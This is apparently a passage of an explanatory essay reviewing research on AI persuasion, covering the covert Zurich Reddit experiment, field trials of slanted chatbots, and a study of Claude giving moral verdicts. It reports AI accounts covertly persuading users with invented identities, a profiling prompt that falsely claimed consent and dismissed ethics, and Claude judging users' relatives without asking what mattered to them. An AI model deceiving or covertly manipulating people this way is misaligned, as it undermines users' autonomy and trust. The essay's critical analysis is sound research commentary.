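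Disclosure is another safeguard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot changed people's views less when they were told it was trying to persuade them. The experiment took place in July 2026, the week before the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. Those duties include telling people when they are dealing with an AI, but Priya could know that and still not know what her hospital wants. Operators with something to hide won't volunteer their aims, and a developer has no aim to disclose if its training produced a slant by accident.

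### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Until late 2026 there was little evidence about what hidden persuasion does to people who simply use a chatbot. In a preregistered field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so
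- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, over ten times as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through such a conversation.

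This is the most relevant evidence so far on covert influence, and it is reassuring, but the estimate of 0.034 is less precise than it looks. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin. Without the adjustment, the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate, though even the larger effect would be only a third of that of the open conversation.

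The average also doesn't show how many users changed their views. The chatbot may have raised its arguments often, and people dismissed them. Or the policy may have come up with only one user in ten, and those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation, which would give an average of 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Hidden persuasion would be weak in the first case, but strong and infrequent in the second. The second would be much more worrying on a subject that users raise themselves, because the chatbot would have more chances to persuade them.

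The timing probably also favoured the open conversation, which came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within ten months.

A difference of 1 percentage point could decide a close referendum, but the shifts Kalla's chatbot produced would largely cancel out in a vote. It argued against whatever each person already thought, so supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions. A government or company would use a chatbot to push everyone the same way. It would gain from moving its opponents, but many of the people the chatbot talked to would already agree.

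### The secret experiment on Reddit

A much less reassuring result comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, often a moral one, and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they give its author a delta (∆).

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used more than 30 AI-run accounts to post comments on the forum without telling anyone. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

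1. A model discarded posts that needed knowledge of recent events.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the post itself, the second also used personal details about its author, and the third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
3. For the second kind, another model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
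4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a further model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the winning reply, and an account posted it after a delay that was typically about 15 minutes.

The AI-run Reddit accounts invented personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault. Another claimed to have been a surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a model can only make up.

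### How persuasive were the accounts?

The draft reports that AI comments using personal details earned a delta 18% of the time, those using only the post 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. No user voiced suspicion that an AI had written the AI comments.

These figures don't show that a model is six times as persuasive as a person. The human rate covers ordinary users' direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, whereas each AI reply was selected as the best of 16 candidates before it was posted. Nobody randomly assigned posts to a human or an AI. The draft also makes a fairer comparison, between the AI accounts and individual users, in which the most successful kind of AI reply did better than 98% of the forum's experts. That result is still impressive, although the experts didn't have 16 candidates to choose from for each reply.

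The researchers also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 they had answered. If people who awarded a delta were less likely to delete their post, this would inflate the success rates. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. This shows how much the success rate depends on which comments are included, though it doesn't correct the draft's rates, because it covers more comments than the draft analysed.

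A delta is also a weaker measure than ratings taken before and after. People may give one for a good point they had overlooked, and nobody asked them a month later what they thought. The draft doesn't compare replies that used false identities with replies that didn't, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the identities helped. The personal details seem to have made little difference, because 18% and 17% are well within each other's margins of error.

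### The objections and the outcome

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. She objected that the researchers had deceived and manipulated people who never agreed to take part. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought they had also harmed the forum, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may no longer be willing to change their minds.

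The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content. That check can't have been strict, since The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

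The instructions for the model that profiled users are also hard to defend. They stated that the users had given informed consent, though none had, and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. A model has to apply any rules its developer trains into it to the situation an operator describes, even if, as here, the description is false.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method is more ethical, but OpenAI had people rate the quality of arguments, and an argument can earn a high rating without changing anyone's view. Researchers could have learned more without deceiving strangers by recruiting people to a similar forum and telling them that some members might be AI.

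Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the project exceptionally challenging. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also judged the risks minimal and at first saw no reason to suppress the findings.

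Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities, and Reddit said it would do more to verify that users are human, as Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports.

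### Where are the effects?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for visible effects of campaigns and governments using models to persuade people, and found none. Such effects should exist if models persuade so well.

His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

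Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have already agreed to pay attention. They sign up for a long conversation, which suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser or a stranger posting online has to get people's attention first. Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

The election results are weaker evidence than they look. Many things affect how people vote, and Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements. The results also come from advertising, whereas models have outperformed people mainly in conversation.

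Text messages are a better test, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That comes to between two and three voters in every thousand. A rough formula shows what this does to the total effect:

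average effect on everyone targeted = share who engage × average effect on those who engage

If a long conversation moves people by 10 points out of 100, and 0.3% of the targeted voters have one, the average shift across all targeted voters is 0.03 points. A model could be more persuasive than any human and still produce an average that small. Doubling the number of people who reply would double the average shift, while improving the model's arguments would hardly increase it.

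Traditional campaigns also face low engagement, so the problem doesn't make such campaigns pointless. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. So models may make persuasion somewhat cheaper without having transformed elections.

Another reply is that we know only about the influence operations that were caught, and those may be the clumsy ones. The Zurich accounts posted for four months without arousing suspicion, and the public learned about them only because the researchers disclosed them. But if secret persuasion were changing very many minds, the changes ought to show up in polls, even if nobody could find the cause.

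In October 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a similar but more hedged assessment, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Linch estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional such as a salesperson. Linch accepts that models beat experts in narrow experiments, and suspects that the experiments may even understate what the newest models could do, but gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to be having in the world.

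Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and even founding new religions. A model could score badly by that definition and still be better than anyone at changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation, so the low overall estimate is compatible with the experiments. But the estimate is less helpful for understanding what happens once a conversation has started.

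Linch counts the Reddit experiment as evidence that AI persuasion works outside the laboratory, and argues that its dishonesty makes it more realistic because people who misuse AI will also lie. That is a fair point about tactics, but users of r/ChangeMyView had asked strangers to change their minds, which makes them even more attentive than most participants in experiments. The result therefore fits Tadepalli's explanation quite well.

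### When people ask for a moral verdict

Moral advice is another case in which people are already attentive. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its users to mention an economic policy, but Priya went to the app with a moral question, described the situation and read the answer carefully because she had to decide what to do. The main obstacle to AI persuasion in politics, getting people's attention, hardly applies to her.

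A general moral slant is also relevant in more conversations than a position on one policy. A chatbot that favours loyalty could apply that slant to questions about Priya's colleague, a brother who drinks or a friend who cheats in exams. But an operator can't choose which subjects come up, so someone who wanted to change opinions about abortion would have to wait for the topic to arise, as Kalla's chatbot did.

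People who ask for advice may also be harder to persuade in some ways. Priya knows her colleague and the ward, and will have to live with the result, unlike someone rating an invented story. She may have half decided already and want support. A chatbot that sides with its users won't lead them all towards one set of principles.

Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, lead them to act against their own values, or involve them handing their moral judgments over to the chatbot.

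In some conversations Claude acted as a moral arbiter. It had normally heard only the user's account, but it called people in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them.

The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe cases of people handing over their moral judgment were even rarer. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

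These rates are low partly because the researchers counted all kinds of conversations with Claude, including programming and many other tasks that involve no moral question. If one conversation in 2,000 were a severe case, and all of these occurred among the one in 50 that asks for personal advice, then one in 40 of those advice conversations would be severe. The real figures could be quite different, but we can't infer much about the risk to someone like Priya from a rate across all conversations.

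Mild influence wouldn't count as severe either. If the app gives Priya a reasonable-sounding paragraph about loyalty and she thinks it over and agrees, she hasn't obviously surrendered her judgment. Yet her case is much closer to what happened in the experiments on moral persuasion than the case of a user who writes "you know better than me". The study therefore shows that extreme dependence on a chatbot's moral verdicts is uncommon, but not how often ordinary advice changes what people think is right.

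It also measured potential harm, because the researchers could read what people typed but usually couldn't see what they did next or what they would have believed otherwise. In some cases, though, people came back, and some of them regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

User ratings suggest how this kind of influence could grow without anyone intending it. Users can give Claude's answers a thumbs up or down, and conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Such conversations also seem to have become a larger share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

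Developers use human feedback to train their models, so if people reward a chatbot for firm verdicts on their relatives, training could make such verdicts more common. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave riskier answers higher scores. They suggest that relying on short-term approval is part of the problem. Developers could ask for some ratings a month later, when someone like Priya would know what came of talking to her colleague first.
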